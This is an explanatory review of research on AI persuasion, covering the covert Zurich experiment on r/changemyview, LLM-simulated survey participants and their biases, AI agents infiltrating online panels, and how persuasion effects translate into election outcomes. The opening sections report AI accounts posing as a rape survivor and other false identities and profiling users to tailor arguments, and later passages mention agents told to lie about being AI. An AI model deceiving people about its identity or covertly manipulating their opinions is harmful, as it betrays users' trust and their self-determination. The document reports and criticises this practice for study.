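On the Reddit forum r/changemyview, people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. If a comment changes their mind, they can award its author a "delta". Researchers from the University of Zurich used these awards to measure whether an LLM could persuade people in a real debate.

404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users* reports that researchers posted more than 1,700 AI-written comments over several months without telling anyone. One account claimed to be a male survivor of statutory rape, another a Black man who opposed Black Lives Matter, and a third someone who worked at a domestic violence shelter. For some comments, a second LLM first used the posting history of the person who had started the discussion to guess their age, gender, ethnicity, location and politics,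 so that the reply could be tailored to them.

The forum's moderators revealed the experiment in April 2025. According to Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns*, the researchers apologised for breaking the forum's rule against AI-generated comments but defended the work as important to society. They said that disclosing the use of AI would have made the study unfeasible, and that they had checked every comment for harm before posting it.

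The university had approved the study and stood by that decision. After the moderators complained, an ethics commission investigated and gave the lead researcher a formal warning. The moderators also asked the university to stop the researchers from publishing the results. The university replied that it had no power to do so, that the risks were minimal, and that suppressing the findings would be disproportionate. The accounts were suspended, and Reddit announced "formal legal demands" against the researchers. They withdrew public access to their preliminary write-up and later decided not to publish the results.

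Casey Fiesler, an information scientist at the University of Colorado, called the experiment one of the worst violations of research ethics she had seen. Sarah Gilbert of Cornell University said it had damaged the forum, because members now have reason to wonder whether they are arguing with a bot. This harm also affects people who never read the AI comments.

### What its data could have shown

The experiment had an advantage over the chatbot studies because people chose their own topics, wrote because they wanted to and did not know they were being studied. Its data could have shown that AI comments can earn deltas in a busy human forum for months without members exposing them as AI.

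The data would have been much weaker evidence that AI persuades better than people. Human members choose which discussions to join, and many may write a quick reply to a question that hardly anyone could settle. Unless the researchers randomly assigned each discussion an AI or a human comment, the AI could have earned deltas at a higher rate because of the discussions it entered. Randomly assigning different kinds of AI comment could have shown whether tailoring helps, but not whether AI is more persuasive than people.

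Users also award deltas publicly, in a forum designed to reward changes of mind. The researchers had no private ratings of users' opinions from before and after the exchange, and no survey months later to show whether any changes lasted. In the contest with expert persuaders, most of the AI's effect had faded by then.

Because the AI used invented identities, a person who awarded a delta to a supposed rape survivor may have been persuaded by the argument or by trust in the survivor's experience. Researchers would need to post the same argument with and without the false biography to separate the two effects. Other members could also read the AI's comments and borrow or answer its points, so even discussions among people might have changed. The researchers screened every comment, so the experiment tested an LLM with a human editor.

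### Keeping the realism and asking for consent

The gain in realism doesn't justify what the researchers did, mainly because they could have learned much of the same with participants' consent. Participants in that contest agreed to take part without knowing whether their partner was human or AI, so researchers can hide who wrote a message while still telling people they are in an experiment.

The extension experiments also show that consent doesn't have to reveal the treatment. All of Piccardi and colleagues' participants knew they were in a study, but most noticed no change. A similar design could test AI comments on a forum. Volunteers would consent after being told that some replies they see during the next three months may come from an AI, and that they will find out afterwards which ones did. An extension would then add an AI reply to some of their discussions, chosen at random. The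 reply would appear only in the volunteer's own browser, so the experiment wouldn't involve anyone who hadn't agreed.

This would be harder to build than a reordered feed. Piccardi and colleagues caution in their guide that inserted posts need working reply and like buttons, or people may behave differently. Warning volunteers might also make them more suspicious of every reply. The comparison would remain fair because the control group would receive the same warning, but the effect could be smaller than among people who suspect nothing. Researchers could estimate how much the warning matters by randomly giving volunteers either a general version or a more specific one.

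Researchers could also work with the forum. A moderator of r/changemyview told Retraction Watch that the moderators are happy to help researchers who approach them beforehand, and listed studies the forum had joined. Members could vote on whether to allow a trial, which would be held in a separate, clearly marked section. Everyone there would know that AI accounts might take part, and anyone who wanted to avoid them could stay in the main forum.

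A copy of a platform gives researchers more control, because they can show everyone the same posts, but participants don't meet their own friends or usual topics there. Researchers can also use old discussions. OpenAI tested its models' persuasiveness with discussions downloaded from r/changemyview, and the subreddit's moderators contrasted this with experiments on people who hadn't agreed to take part. Using old discussions avoids deceiving anyone in a live conversation, but the person who started the discussion can no longer answer or change their mind.

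None of these designs requires an AI to pretend to be a victim of abuse, because an LLM can make an argument without claiming any personal experience. To test how much a false personal story adds to an argument, researchers can recruit people who have agreed to some deception, use less painful subjects, and tell participants the truth immediately afterwards.

Experiments can harm participants even when they have consented. Piccardi and colleagues showed some participants more hostile posts, which made them angrier and colder towards their opponents. The toxicity filter was meant to improve people's feeds but worsened their mental health. In longer experiments, researchers should therefore check participants' well-being during the treatment and decide in advance what result would make them stop.

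## AI agents in place of human participants

Many of the experiments above needed thousands of participants to study a narrow question, and some left participants angrier or lonelier. Researchers can avoid both problems by using LLMs in place of people. A simulated participant, or agent, is an LLM instructed to answer as a certain kind of person would, such as a retired bus driver with conservative views. A team can run thousands of discussions, repeat one with a single sentence changed, and show agents abuse or propaganda without hurting anyone. But it is hard to find out whether people would react as the agents do.

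### A simulation step by step

Grisold and Schneider (2026), in *GenAI as an 'Invisible Hand' in Opinion Dynamics*, simulated groups that discuss controversial statements while their members also consult an AI. One of the 50 statements was that parents should have the right to genetically modify their unborn children. LLMs played both the people and the AI adviser:

1. An agent receives a profile, with traits such as age, religion and politics. It rates the statement on a five-point scale and gives a short explanation.
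2. It sees another member's rating and explanation. Members with similar profiles meet more often.
3. In most settings it also sees a rating and explanation from the adviser.
4. It keeps its last four encounters in memory and rates the statement again.
5. The exchange repeats until the agent has been through seven rounds of discussion.

The adviser had instructions to agree with the user, disagree or stay neutral. It received either no information about the user, the user's profile, or the user's latest answer. These nine combinations, plus discussions without an adviser, make ten settings. Half of the groups had four similar members, and the other half had seven members who were more varied. With 100 groups and 50 statements, the ten settings give 50,000 discussions. Grisold and Schneider report this total, although running every discussion on each of the three LLMs would give 150,000. Testing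 the ten settings on people, with 130 groups of each kind per setting, would take 14,300 participants for a single statement.

The main measure is the absolute difference between the average final rating with an adviser and the average without one. In the varied groups, an adviser that disagreed shifted the average by 0.123 points without information about the user and by 0.211 with the user's profile (*p* < 0.001). A neutral adviser with no information shifted it by 0.069 points in varied groups and 0.123 in similar ones (*p* < 0.01).

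Grisold and Schneider turn these results into seven hypotheses for studies with people. They predict that an adviser has more influence if it knows the user's profile, especially when it takes a side, and that knowing the profile matters more than knowing the user's last answer. Disagreement based on a profile should move people further than agreement. They also expect advisers to matter more where people rarely hear other views, and outside views from an adviser to stop like-minded groups from reinforcing their opinions. They acknowledge that none of this is direct evidence about people, so their suggestion that regulators might require LLM providers to tell models to "be neutral" goes further than the study can support.

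Human evidence gives some reason to doubt the prediction about profiles. In the largest persuasion experiment, personal information made chatbots barely more persuasive, whereas in the simulation the profile raised the effect by about 70 percent.

Part of the pattern may also come from the measure, which is the absolute change in the average rating. An adviser that disagrees with each user's last answer lowers supporters' ratings and raises opponents', so the average can stay the same even if everyone moves. An adviser that doesn't know the answer can only argue against the statement, which pushes everyone in the same direction. This could explain why a disagreeing adviser that knew the last answer had less effect (0.098) than one that didn't (0.123). Chance differences between runs also increase the measure, probably by more in groups of four, which supply fewer ratings than groups of seven.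 Comparing two batches of discussions without any adviser would show how much of the effect is due to chance.

### What more runs cannot fix

A simulation's error about people has two parts. Random error shrinks as the number of runs *n* grows, but bias, the gap between what agents do on average and what people would do, stays the same:

average squared error = bias² + σ²/*n*

where σ is the standard deviation between runs. Suppose agents end up 0.1 more polarized than people would, and σ is 0.3, about what Gaubert and colleagues found in their Grok-only networks. With ten runs, the 95 percent interval is about ±0.19 and will usually include the human value. With 1,000 runs it is about ±0.02 and will almost certainly exclude it. The *p*-values in Grisold and Schneider's study come from comparing 50 statements, so they indicate whether the same three LLMs would behave similarly on other statements.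 They can't indicate whether people would.

### What agents have to match

To measure the bias, researchers have to compare agents with people on average answers, the spread of answers, differences between subgroups and the response to a treatment. For experiments, the response to a treatment matters most:

simulated effect = true effect + error in the treatment group − error in the control group

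If agents rate a new bus line 10 points too high both with and without AI in the discussion, the errors cancel and the simulated effect of AI is correct. The simulated effect will be wrong if an AI's arguments persuade the agents more than they would persuade residents, even if the agents' ratings without AI perfectly match an ordinary survey of residents.

Agents often fail the easier comparisons too. Jang, Min and colleagues (2026), in *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation*, gave GPT-6 Sol the profiles of 640 fictional Koreans and asked eight questions from national surveys. Within demographic groups, the share of agents choosing an answer differed from the share of real people by 29 percentage points on average. Where real groups differed from each other, the agents got the direction of the difference right in 49 of 110 comparisons and reversed it in 51. The agents also resembled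 each other too much. Given the original questionnaire, two agents of the same sex, age group, education and region chose the same two options 46 to 47 percent of the time, compared with 4 to 8 percent for two real people.

North American results are similar. *When LLMs Speak for Groups* (Ratto, 2026) compared three leading LLMs with ten surveys and found that using the survey's overall average for every group would have been more accurate than using the models' answers for each group. The models did worst on people with less education, low incomes or no work, and on ethnic minorities. Digital twins, which are agents based on specific real people, don't solve the problem. *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?* (Smith, 2026), a Pew Research Center report, says that digital twins estimate the public mood poorly and are especially error-prone for Republicans and Black adults. *Digital Twins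 are Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) found an average correlation of only 0.20 between the twins' answers and those of the people they copied.

### Predicting the results of experiments

LLMs do better at predicting which treatments work. In *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues had GPT-4 simulate the participants of 70 American survey experiments. The predicted effects correlated with the actual effects at 0.85, at least as well as human forecasters' predictions did. The correlation stayed high for experiments that weren't public when GPT-4's training data ended, so memorized results can't fully explain it. But the economist Steve Bickley notes in a commentary on the published study that the predicted effects were about twice as large as the real ones. Training on past experiments can improve such predictions. In *Finetuning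 LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments*, Kolluri, Wu and colleagues trained models on 2.9 million responses from 210 experiments, and their best model's predictions for new studies matched the distribution of human answers 36 percent better.

A single simulated effect may be unreliable even when the correlation with human results is high. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (Hullman, Broska and colleagues, 2026) discusses a replication of 156 experiments in which LLMs reproduced up to 81 percent of the main effects. They also produced significant results for up to 83 percent of the effects that had not been significant in people, depending on the model. At those rates, a significant simulated effect would be about as likely where people showed no effect as where they showed one. Some of the human null results may be real effects that small samples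 missed, but probably not most.

Interactions, where one factor changes the effect of another, are even harder for AI agents to reproduce. *The AI interviewer* cites a replication of 154 experiments in which GPT-4 recovered 76 percent of main effects but 47 percent of interactions. Several of Grisold and Schneider's hypotheses are interactions, including that a profile matters more when the adviser takes a side.

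Results can also depend on details that shouldn't matter. *Exploring the Limits of Large Language Models* (Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues, 2025) slightly reworded 30 moral scenarios and found that the match between LLMs and people fell significantly. In the 41,904 trials of *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (2026), some classic psychological effects appeared only when the prompt named the experiment, which suggests that the agents were repeating a textbook result.

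Researchers can also adjust agents until their results match those of people. In one condition of a classic experiment on learned helplessness, people failed to stop a noise 50 percent of the time. In *Simulating Human Behavior with the Psychological-mechanism Agent* (Dong, Liu and colleagues, 2025), a standard agent failed 5 percent of the time, which rose to 53 percent after the researchers added simulated moods and self-reflection. To show that the redesigned agent behaves like people, they would need to use it, unchanged, to predict how people behave in a new experiment. This test is impossible for experiments too dangerous to run on people, which are among the most tempting uses of simulation.

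### When agents talk to each other

Errors in single answers can grow in a group, because each agent's message influences the next. *DEBATE* (Chuang, Tu and colleagues, 2025) recorded discussions in 697 groups of four people. Members gave a private opinion on a six-point scale, exchanged posts and chatted with each of the other three in turn, then gave their private opinion again. For a test sample, the researchers built a digital twin of each member, gave it that person's starting opinion and first post, and let the twins continue the discussion.

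The standard deviation of private opinions within a group fell by 0.10 among people and by 0.34 among AI twins running on Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta. When the twins were trained on other groups' conversations, the drop was 0.06. An AI mediator would be hard to test on the untrained twins, because their opinions converge strongly even without one.

Chuang and colleagues link the convergence to twins responding too strongly to their partners. But a twin that rates a statement 1 out of 6 can only meet partners with the same or a higher rating, so drifting to the middle for any reason looks like being persuaded. Jang and colleagues included a control that separates persuasion from other causes of drift. Their agents discussed policies in groups of six, and 35 to 50 percent changed sides. In five of six LLMs, the groups ended up with nearly the same split of opinion when agents wrote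 the same number of contributions without seeing anyone else's, so most of the apparent deliberation didn't depend on what other agents wrote.

Jang and colleagues also re-created a 2017 deliberative poll on whether South Korea should finish building two nuclear reactors, using 498 agents based on the records of real respondents. Among real participants who took a side, support for finishing the reactors rose from 57.0 percent to 59.3 percent after they had studied the issue, and was 59.2 percent after three days of deliberation. Support among the agents started between 29 and 89 percent, depending on the LLM, and ended between 31 and 49 percent. Unlike the real participants, the agents in all six simulations ended with a majority against finishing the reactors. However, the agents knew only five facts about each person and had a much more limited discussion than the real panel.

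Findings of conformity among agents could easily mislead in the same way. In *Social Dynamics as Critical Vulnerabilities that Undermine Objective Decision-Making in LLM Collectives* (Ko, Shin and colleagues, 2026), one agent answered a factual or reasoning question after reading the answers of five others, some of which deliberately argued for a wrong answer. Most models' accuracy held up against one or two such opponents but collapsed with three. Gemma 3 12B's accuracy fell below 10 percent when all five argued for a wrong answer.

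Ko and colleagues compare this with Solomon Asch's experiments of the 1950s, in which people often went along with a majority that was obviously wrong. But their agent had instructions to combine the opinions it read, and it had no reputation to protect. People may give in to avoid standing out, or they may resist because a unanimous group looks coordinated, as some of Lee and Lee's participants did when three chatbots opposed them. The tendency also depends on the set-up among agents. Jang and colleagues' agents were less likely to accept an argument when it came from a fellow participant than when it had no source. The result is a warning for anyone whose AI assistant consults other AIs, but it doesn't show that three bots can overturn a resident's judgement in a town forum.

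### AI in panels that should be human

AI can also replace participants without the researchers knowing. Some people paste a chatbot's answers into a survey, and others let an AI agent complete all of it. The incentive to do this is strongest in opt-in panels, which anyone can join. The Pew Research Center calculates that someone with five bot accounts, each taking 200 one-dollar surveys a day, could hypothetically earn $30,000 a month. In Pew's own panel, which people can't join with several accounts, the same person would earn about $22.

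Fully automated respondents still seem rare on at least one major recruitment site. *Generative Gap Filling* (2026) cites a test in which 98 percent of respondents on Prolific passed a video attention check, compared with 17 percent of AI agents. If every respondent who failed was an agent, and agents on Prolific also pass 17 percent of the time, agents would make up about 2.4 percent of respondents. However, the check doesn't detect people who watch the video and then paste in a chatbot's answer. This varies between sites, and *A Penny for Your Prompts* (2026) found significantly more of it on Amazon's MTurk.

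A small share of AI matters more in group experiments than in surveys. If 2 percent of participants are secretly AI agents, at least one will be present in 6 percent of "human-only" groups of three, 38 percent of groups of 24 (the size of Chen and colleagues' description game), and 98 percent of networks with 200 turns (the size of Gaubert and colleagues' human network). Hidden agents would usually make the human control group more like the group with AI, which would hide part of the difference between them. But they could also exaggerate the measured effect, because agents may react more strongly than people to a treatment, and because their similar answers can shrink the standard deviation and so inflate Cohen's *d*.

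Text pasted from a chatbot is a particular danger when the control task involves writing. If people in Li and colleagues' writing condition had asked a chatbot to do the task, the experiment would have compared two kinds of AI use.

*No Easy Fix for Bogus Respondents in Online Opt-In Polls* (Atske, 2026) reports that removing bogus respondents generally improves the data, but no single method reliably solves the problem. *A Penny for Your Prompts* recommends telling people explicitly not to use AI, asking afterwards whether they did, recording keystrokes and including open-ended attention checks. Blocking copy and paste lowered data quality on MTurk. Browser agents often said they were AI when asked, though a fraudster could presumably instruct them to lie.

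Where possible, researchers should apply these checks before assigning people to conditions, because excluding people afterward can bias the comparison just as dropout does. For example, in a test of a writing assistant, software that detects AI-written text would flag people in the treatment group for using the tool they were given.

### Pilot tool or evidence about the public

The best argument for simulation is that researchers already choose their treatments with little evidence. A team that can pay for only two conditions with people has to drop eight of Grisold and Schneider's ten, and a forecast that ranks treatments well is better than a guess. Bickley notes that LLM predictions combined with human forecasts were more accurate than either alone. Simulations can also reveal faults in the materials. *UnexpectedParrots* (2026) uses agents' written reasoning to check whether different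 groups would understand a question as intended. Jang and colleagues, despite their negative results, see promise in using simulated debates to collect arguments for people to examine. A mistake at this stage does little harm because people still take part in the real experiment. But researchers shouldn't base the sample size on the simulated effect, because if it is twice the real one, the sample will be four times too small.

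Agents can also supplement human data in the final analysis. In statistical calibration, which Hullman and colleagues recommend over simple substitution, an LLM predicts the answers of the real participants and of many simulated ones. The researchers measure the prediction error on the real participants and subtract it from the simulated average. According to *Using large language models as a source of human behavioral data* (van Loon and Kanopka, 2026), the gain in precision depends on the correlation *r* between predictions and real answers. Even with unlimited predictions, the effective sample grows by a factor of at most about 1/(1 − *r*²). At *r* = 0.20, the average for digital twins, 1,000 participants would give at most the precision of about 1,042. Asking participants for their opinion before the treatment would probably improve precision more.

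The case against treating simulations as evidence about the public would hold even if their error rates fell. Recht (2026), in *Frontiers in Making up People*, distinguishes a measurement, which has to be tied to something that exists, from a forecast. A poll measures residents' opinions by asking them, while a simulation forecasts what they would say. Forecasts are legitimate where they are later checked against results, as in elections. Verasight's *Did Synthetic "Polls" Beat Real Surveys in the 2026 Senate Elections?* reports a typical error of 8.3 points for synthetic polls in 14 races, compared with 6.4 for polling averages, though Verasight sells surveys of real people.

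Most questions in public deliberation are not decided by an election, so there is no vote result to check a simulation against. If a county simulated its residents' views on a new bus line, it would have to ask the residents to find out whether the simulation was right. The groups that Ratto found LLMs represent worst, such as people with low incomes, would also have the most to lose if the county didn't ask.

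## From experimental effects to public opinion and elections

Even an experiment with real people measures effects only on those who take part, while an election also depends on people the AI never reached. To estimate the effect on the public from an experiment, we need to know how many people encounter the AI, how closely they attend to it, how much it changes their opinions and how much of that change lasts. Opposing messages can cancel part of the change, conversations between people can spread it, and many people change an opinion without changing their vote.

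### How 3 points become 0.12

Suppose a chatbot argues for a national bus subsidy and 10 percent of adults talk to it. Their support rises by 3 points on a scale from 0 to 100, and 40 percent of that rise remains on election day. The average shift across all adults is

0.10 × 3 × 0.40 = 0.12 points.

These numbers are hypothetical, although 40 percent is close to the share of the effect that remained after a month in persuasion experiments. In the contest between AI and expert persuaders, about 15 percent remained after 5 to 10 months, which would reduce the result to 0.045 points. The calculation also assumes that people at home pay as much attention as participants in a study. If half of them skim the answers and don't change their minds, the result falls from 0.12 to 0.06 points.

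A shift of 0.12 points on an opinion scale does not mean that 0.12 percent of voters will change their vote. Someone who moves from 20 to 23 still opposes the subsidy, and someone who moves from 49 to 52 now supports it but may vote based on crime or taxes instead. If 0.12 percent of voters did switch from one candidate to the other, the result would change only in a very close race. Among a million voters, 1,200 would switch, and the margin would change by 2,400 votes because each switch takes a vote from one candidate and gives it to the other.

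Evidence on whether AI changes behaviour is mixed. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues found large effects on petition signing, but these effects didn't correspond to the effects on opinion. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026), participants decided how much of a possible £97 lottery prize to give to a malaria charity. Some first discussed the decision with ChatGPT-5.5 or another person, but neither conversation detectably changed how much people gave. With roughly 143 people per condition, the experiment could reliably detect only differences of about a third of a standard deviation or more.

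### Spread, opposition and shared systems

If conversations between people doubled the AI's effect, as in the earlier toy group, it would rise from 0.12 to 0.24 points. A rival chatbot that reached another 10 percent of adults and moved them 2 points against the subsidy, with the same persistence, would cancel 0.08 of the original 0.12 points, leaving 0.04. If everyone had read a warning as effective as those in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, which cut persuasion by 46 percent, the original 0.12 points would fall to about 0.065.

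The net shift also depends on whether people use the same system. If one assistant serves everybody, the shift is the full 0.12 points. Suppose instead that ten assistants share the users equally, and each moves its own users by 3 points in a direction independent of the others. Their effects then partly cancel, and the typical net shift is about 0.12/√10, or 0.04 points.

Competition between companies doesn't guarantee independent slants. Tsirtsis and colleagues found that models from different developers mostly slanted edits the same way. With *k* assistants whose slants have a correlation of ρ, the typical net shift is the single-assistant shift multiplied by

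√[(1 + (*k* − 1)ρ)/*k*].

For ten assistants and a correlation of 0.5, this factor is 0.74, so about 0.09 of the 0.12 points remains. Competing systems could also push people apart without changing the average, if supporters and opponents each choose an assistant that agrees with them.

### How many voters ask a chatbot

*Few Americans Say They Are Asking AI Chatbots for 2026 Election Information* (Van Green, 2026) reports that in mid-October 2026, 8 percent of U.S. adults were using chatbots for help with the November midterm elections, based on a Pew Research Center survey of 5,273 people. Of these users, 76 percent wanted to know candidates' positions and 71 percent wanted to check something they had heard, according to *Pew finds 8% of U.S. adults use AI chatbots for election information* (2026). Forty percent, or about 3 percent of all adults, wanted suggestions about how to choose whom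 to vote for.

Exposure among voters may differ from exposure among all adults. In the Pew survey, 11 percent of adults under 50 used chatbots for election information, compared with 4 percent of older adults. If people under 50 cast 35 percent of the votes, and voters use chatbots as often as non-voters of the same age, exposure among voters is about 6.5 percent. But people who look up candidates are probably more likely to vote than others their age, which would raise the figure.

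Other surveys give higher numbers because they ask broader questions. In May, 15 percent of voters planned to seek political information from chatbots, according to *Who's Asking AI About the 2026 Election?*, though they may not all do so. In Verasight's *Views on AI in elections* (2026), 56 percent of adults said they never use chatbots to learn about politics, so up to 44 percent do so at least occasionally. In the same survey, 63 percent were uncomfortable using one to choose a candidate.

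The share of American adults who get news from chatbots at least sometimes rose from 9 percent in 2025 to 15 percent in August 2026, though only 1 percent prefer to get news this way (Haner, 2026, *The Share of Americans Who Get News From AI Chatbots*).

Far more people see AI text without looking for it. *Americans Increasingly Say They See AI Summaries in Search Results* (Eddy, 2026) reports that 77 percent of adults see AI search summaries at least sometimes. If all of them saw a slanted summary about the bus subsidy and 40 percent of its effect lasted, an initial effect of just 0.4 points would produce the same 0.12 points as the chatbot. The large persuasion experiments tested conversations, so they can't show whether a search summary has even that small an effect.

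### Audits of answers are not evidence about votes

Several teams tested how AI systems answer voters' questions. For States United's *AI and Elections*, researchers asked ChatGPT and Google's AI search common questions about voting. In autumn 2025, 8.2 percent of ChatGPT's answers and 6.9 percent of Google's contained a factual error. In early 2026, the researchers found no errors in 402 answers, but many were incomplete. ChatGPT left out candidates in 88.9 percent of its answers about who was running for governor.

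Other audits give very different figures. Kevin Greene of Princeton University found that answers about voting procedures and eligibility were accurate about 92 to 95 percent of the time, but less often in Spanish (reported in Bode and Groome, *What We Now Know About AI and Elections*, 2026). In a study by Forum AI, nearly 36 percent of answers about elections had at least one factual error (reported in Bloomberg Government, *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms*, 2026). The audits covered different questions, systems and dates, so these figures can't be combined into a single error rate. MIT researchers studying chatbots' election answers told the New York Times that it was too early for firm conclusions about systematic bias or accuracy (Hsu, *Voters Are Asking A.I. About Elections. The Answers Can Vary by User*).

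A chatbot's error rate also needs to be compared with the alternatives. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) found that chatbots left false narratives entirely unchallenged less often than the relevant links on a search engine's first page offered only false information. Yamil Velez, a political scientist at Columbia University, argues in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that most voters won't spend hours researching candidates at the county clerk's office, so without a chatbot they may have much less information.

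None of these audits measured votes. A wrong answer affects an election only if a voter asks the question, believes the answer and acts on it. Still, many people can get wrong answers. Eight percent of American adults used chatbots for election information, and about 40 percent of those users asked about registration, polling places or postal voting. If each asked one question and 5 to 8 percent of the answers were wrong, 400,000 to 700,000 people got a wrong answer. Some could have missed a deadline without changing their opinion of any candidate, so researchers should measure turnout separately from persuasion.

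Just before the election, McQue (2026) reported in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* that chatbots also recommended candidates to some users. To find out whether such recommendations change votes, researchers would need a comparison group of similar voters who received none.

### A deliberation and an election one year later

James Fishkin and his colleagues followed participants in a large online deliberative poll until shortly before the 2022 midterm elections. In 2021, a nationally representative sample of 962 Americans discussed climate and energy policy in 104 small video groups. An automated moderator limited each contribution to 45 seconds, encouraged quiet members to speak and intervened when someone was uncivil. A control group of 661 people from the same survey panel did not deliberate. Both groups answered questionnaires before and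 after the deliberation, and again in October 2022.

Right after the deliberation, participants' opinions had changed significantly on 66 of 72 questions, mostly towards more action on climate change. Republicans and Democrats also moved closer together. A year later, the researchers asked people which party they wanted to control Congress and how important climate was to their vote. Among those who considered climate most important, people who had deliberated were 10 percent more likely than the control group to want a Democratic Congress. Among those who considered it unimportant, people who had deliberated were 23 percent less likely to want one. The researchers found no such pattern for crime or democracy, which the groups hadn't discussed.

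Fishkin's team concludes that deliberation helped people connect their policy priorities with their vote. The long follow-up is valuable because a survey on the last day can't measure whether effects last through a year of other news. The control group lived through the same year, so general changes in the political mood can't by themselves explain a difference between the two groups.

The deliberators had agreed to long discussions, while the control group had agreed only to surveys, so the two groups may have differed from the start. The researchers drew the two samples separately and used weights and statistical adjustments to make them comparable, but these methods account only for recorded traits. People who answered again a year later may also differ from those who didn't.

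A less obvious problem is that the researchers measured the importance of climate after the deliberation, which may itself have changed who considered climate important. Suppose 50 of 100 people favour the Democrats whether or not they deliberate:

| | Put climate first | Don't put climate first |
|---|---|---|
| Without deliberation | 14 of 20 favour Democrats (70%) | 36 of 80 favour Democrats (45%) |
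| After ten more Democrats put climate first | 24 of 30 favour Democrats (80%) | 26 of 70 favour Democrats (37%) |

Support for the Democrats rises in one column and falls in the other, as in the real results, even though nobody has changed sides. Fishkin's team adjusted for party and initial opinions, so this is less likely to explain the whole pattern. Comparing everyone who deliberated with the entire control group would avoid the problem.

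The study also measured the preferences people stated before the election, so it doesn't show how they voted. It can't isolate the automated moderator's effect, because participants also read briefings and heard experts, and no group had a human moderator.

### Who takes part and what they discuss

Most of the persuasion experiments paid people to hold a conversation. Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, tested how hard it is to get people to start one without recruiting them for a survey. They advertised a chatbot on Meta's platforms and offered people $1 to talk to it. Of the 8,253 users who saw the advertisement, 73 (0.9 percent) wrote at least two messages. Paid participants on the recruitment site Prolific also engaged more with the chatbot than people who came through the advertisements, so the Prolific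 participants' opinions may have been easier to change.

People may also pay less attention to a message outside an experiment. Chen, Kalla and colleagues asked 12 academics and campaign professionals how much of a video's effect in a survey experiment would remain if the video ran as an unskippable YouTube advertisement. Their median guess was 14 percent, and their guesses ranged from 1 to 60 percent.

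Researchers also usually choose the topic and tell the AI which side to take. Bode and Groome describe an analysis of real conversations with Grok and ChatGPT in which 5 to 18 percent of queries were political. Users asked for facts, such as the date of an election, much more often than for judgements, such as whom to vote for. An experiment in which a chatbot argues for one policy for ten minutes provides little evidence about the effect of asking such questions.

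Most of the large persuasion studies took place in Britain or the United States. Results could differ in a country with many parties, where voters who leave one party have several others to choose from, or in one with compulsory voting, where AI has less room to affect turnout. They could also depend on how well models handle the country's language.

### Results that may not outlast the model

Developers often replace models before researchers publish results about them. In their 2025 experiments, Chen, Kalla and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet were about as persuasive as videos of people. A year later, Chen, Kalla and Le tested seven newer models with 19,145 people and found the models more persuasive than campaign advertisements. The newer chatbots wrote a median of 614 words, up from 281 in the earlier comparison with short advertisements, so better arguments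 may explain only part of the change. OpenAI has already released successors to GPT-5, one of the seven models tested.

Products can also change during a study. In February 2026, while States United was collecting answers, Google's AI search began answering election questions with lists of links instead of written summaries. The share of answers that mentioned an official state election website fell from 55.6 percent to zero.

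A finding is more likely to survive a change of model if it depends mainly on how people behave:

| Finding | Likely to survive? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Most of a conversation's effect on opinion fades within months | Yes | The effect of human persuaders faded too |
| Writers rarely change AI wording | Yes | Better text gives them less reason to edit |
| People struggle to recognise AI agents in a group chat | Yes | Newer models can imitate people at least as well |
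| How far a chatbot moves opinion | Needs repeating | The comparison with advertisements changed within a year |
| The direction in which an AI slants edits | Needs repeating | Developers can change it through training or instructions |
| The share of AI agents that disrupts agreement | Needs repeating | A smaller model gave a different result |
| The accuracy of answers about voting | Needs repeating before each election | Rules, candidates and products change |

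### Small campaign effects and cheap conversations

Political scientists have good reason to expect small effects. Chen, Kalla and colleagues cite a review of 49 field experiments by Joshua Kalla and David Broockman, which found that campaign contact had minimal persuasive effects in general elections. Voters already have opinions and pay limited attention to politics, and Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues note that AI doesn't obviously remove either obstacle to persuasion. Messages also tend to differ much more in how many people see them than in how persuasive they are.

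However, AI conversations are cheap, responsive and already part of daily life. Chen, Kalla and colleagues paid about 5 cents for computing per conversation. They estimate that a chatbot costs $48 to $74 per persuaded voter, including recruitment, compared with $100 for conventional advertising.

That comparison depends heavily on the researchers' assumption that chatbots keep their full experimental effect in the real world, while advertisements keep 1 percent, the lowest of the experts' guesses. At the median guess of 14 percent, advertising would cost about $7 per persuaded voter. Advertisements would match the cheapest chatbot's cost per persuaded voter if they kept 2.1 percent of their effect. A "persuaded voter" here is someone who supports a policy five weeks later, which may not change their vote.

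The case for a larger effect is stronger for assistants that people already use, because nobody has to pay for their attention. Small effects could also accumulate. If 40 percent of a shift remains after a month, about 80 percent remains after a week. Suppose a weekly conversation moves someone by 0.5 points each time. The total shift then approaches

0.5 / (1 − 0.8) = 2.5 points,

five times the effect of one conversation. This assumes that the tenth conversation is as persuasive as the first, which is doubtful if it repeats the same arguments.

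Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues also point out that companies could gain influence by deciding which positions their models will argue for. A rival campaign can respond to an advertisement, but it may not know that an AI assistant has given millions of people slightly slanted answers in private.

The evidence supports expecting small effects from campaigns that have to persuade voters to open a chatbot. There is much weaker evidence that effects will be small for everyday assistants and search summaries, which reach people without a campaign and might influence them repeatedly.

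### Encouragement, staggered rollout and voting records

An encouragement design can measure the effect of everyday use without forcing anyone to use AI. Researchers randomly choose some people and encourage them to use an assistant for election questions, for example by offering free access and weekly reminders. They compare everyone they encouraged, including those who ignored the offer, with everyone they didn't. Dividing the difference in opinion by the difference in use gives the effect on people who used the assistant because of the encouragement.

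Suppose 28 percent of the encouraged group use the assistant, compared with 8 percent of the comparison group, and average support for a policy differs by 0.6 points. Dividing 0.6 by the 0.20 difference in use gives an estimated effect of 3 points on people who used the assistant because of the encouragement. This estimate is valid only if the encouragement affects opinions solely through use of the assistant. A reminder that also makes people read more newspapers would violate that assumption, so the comparison group could receive equally frequent reminders to use an ordinary voter guide.

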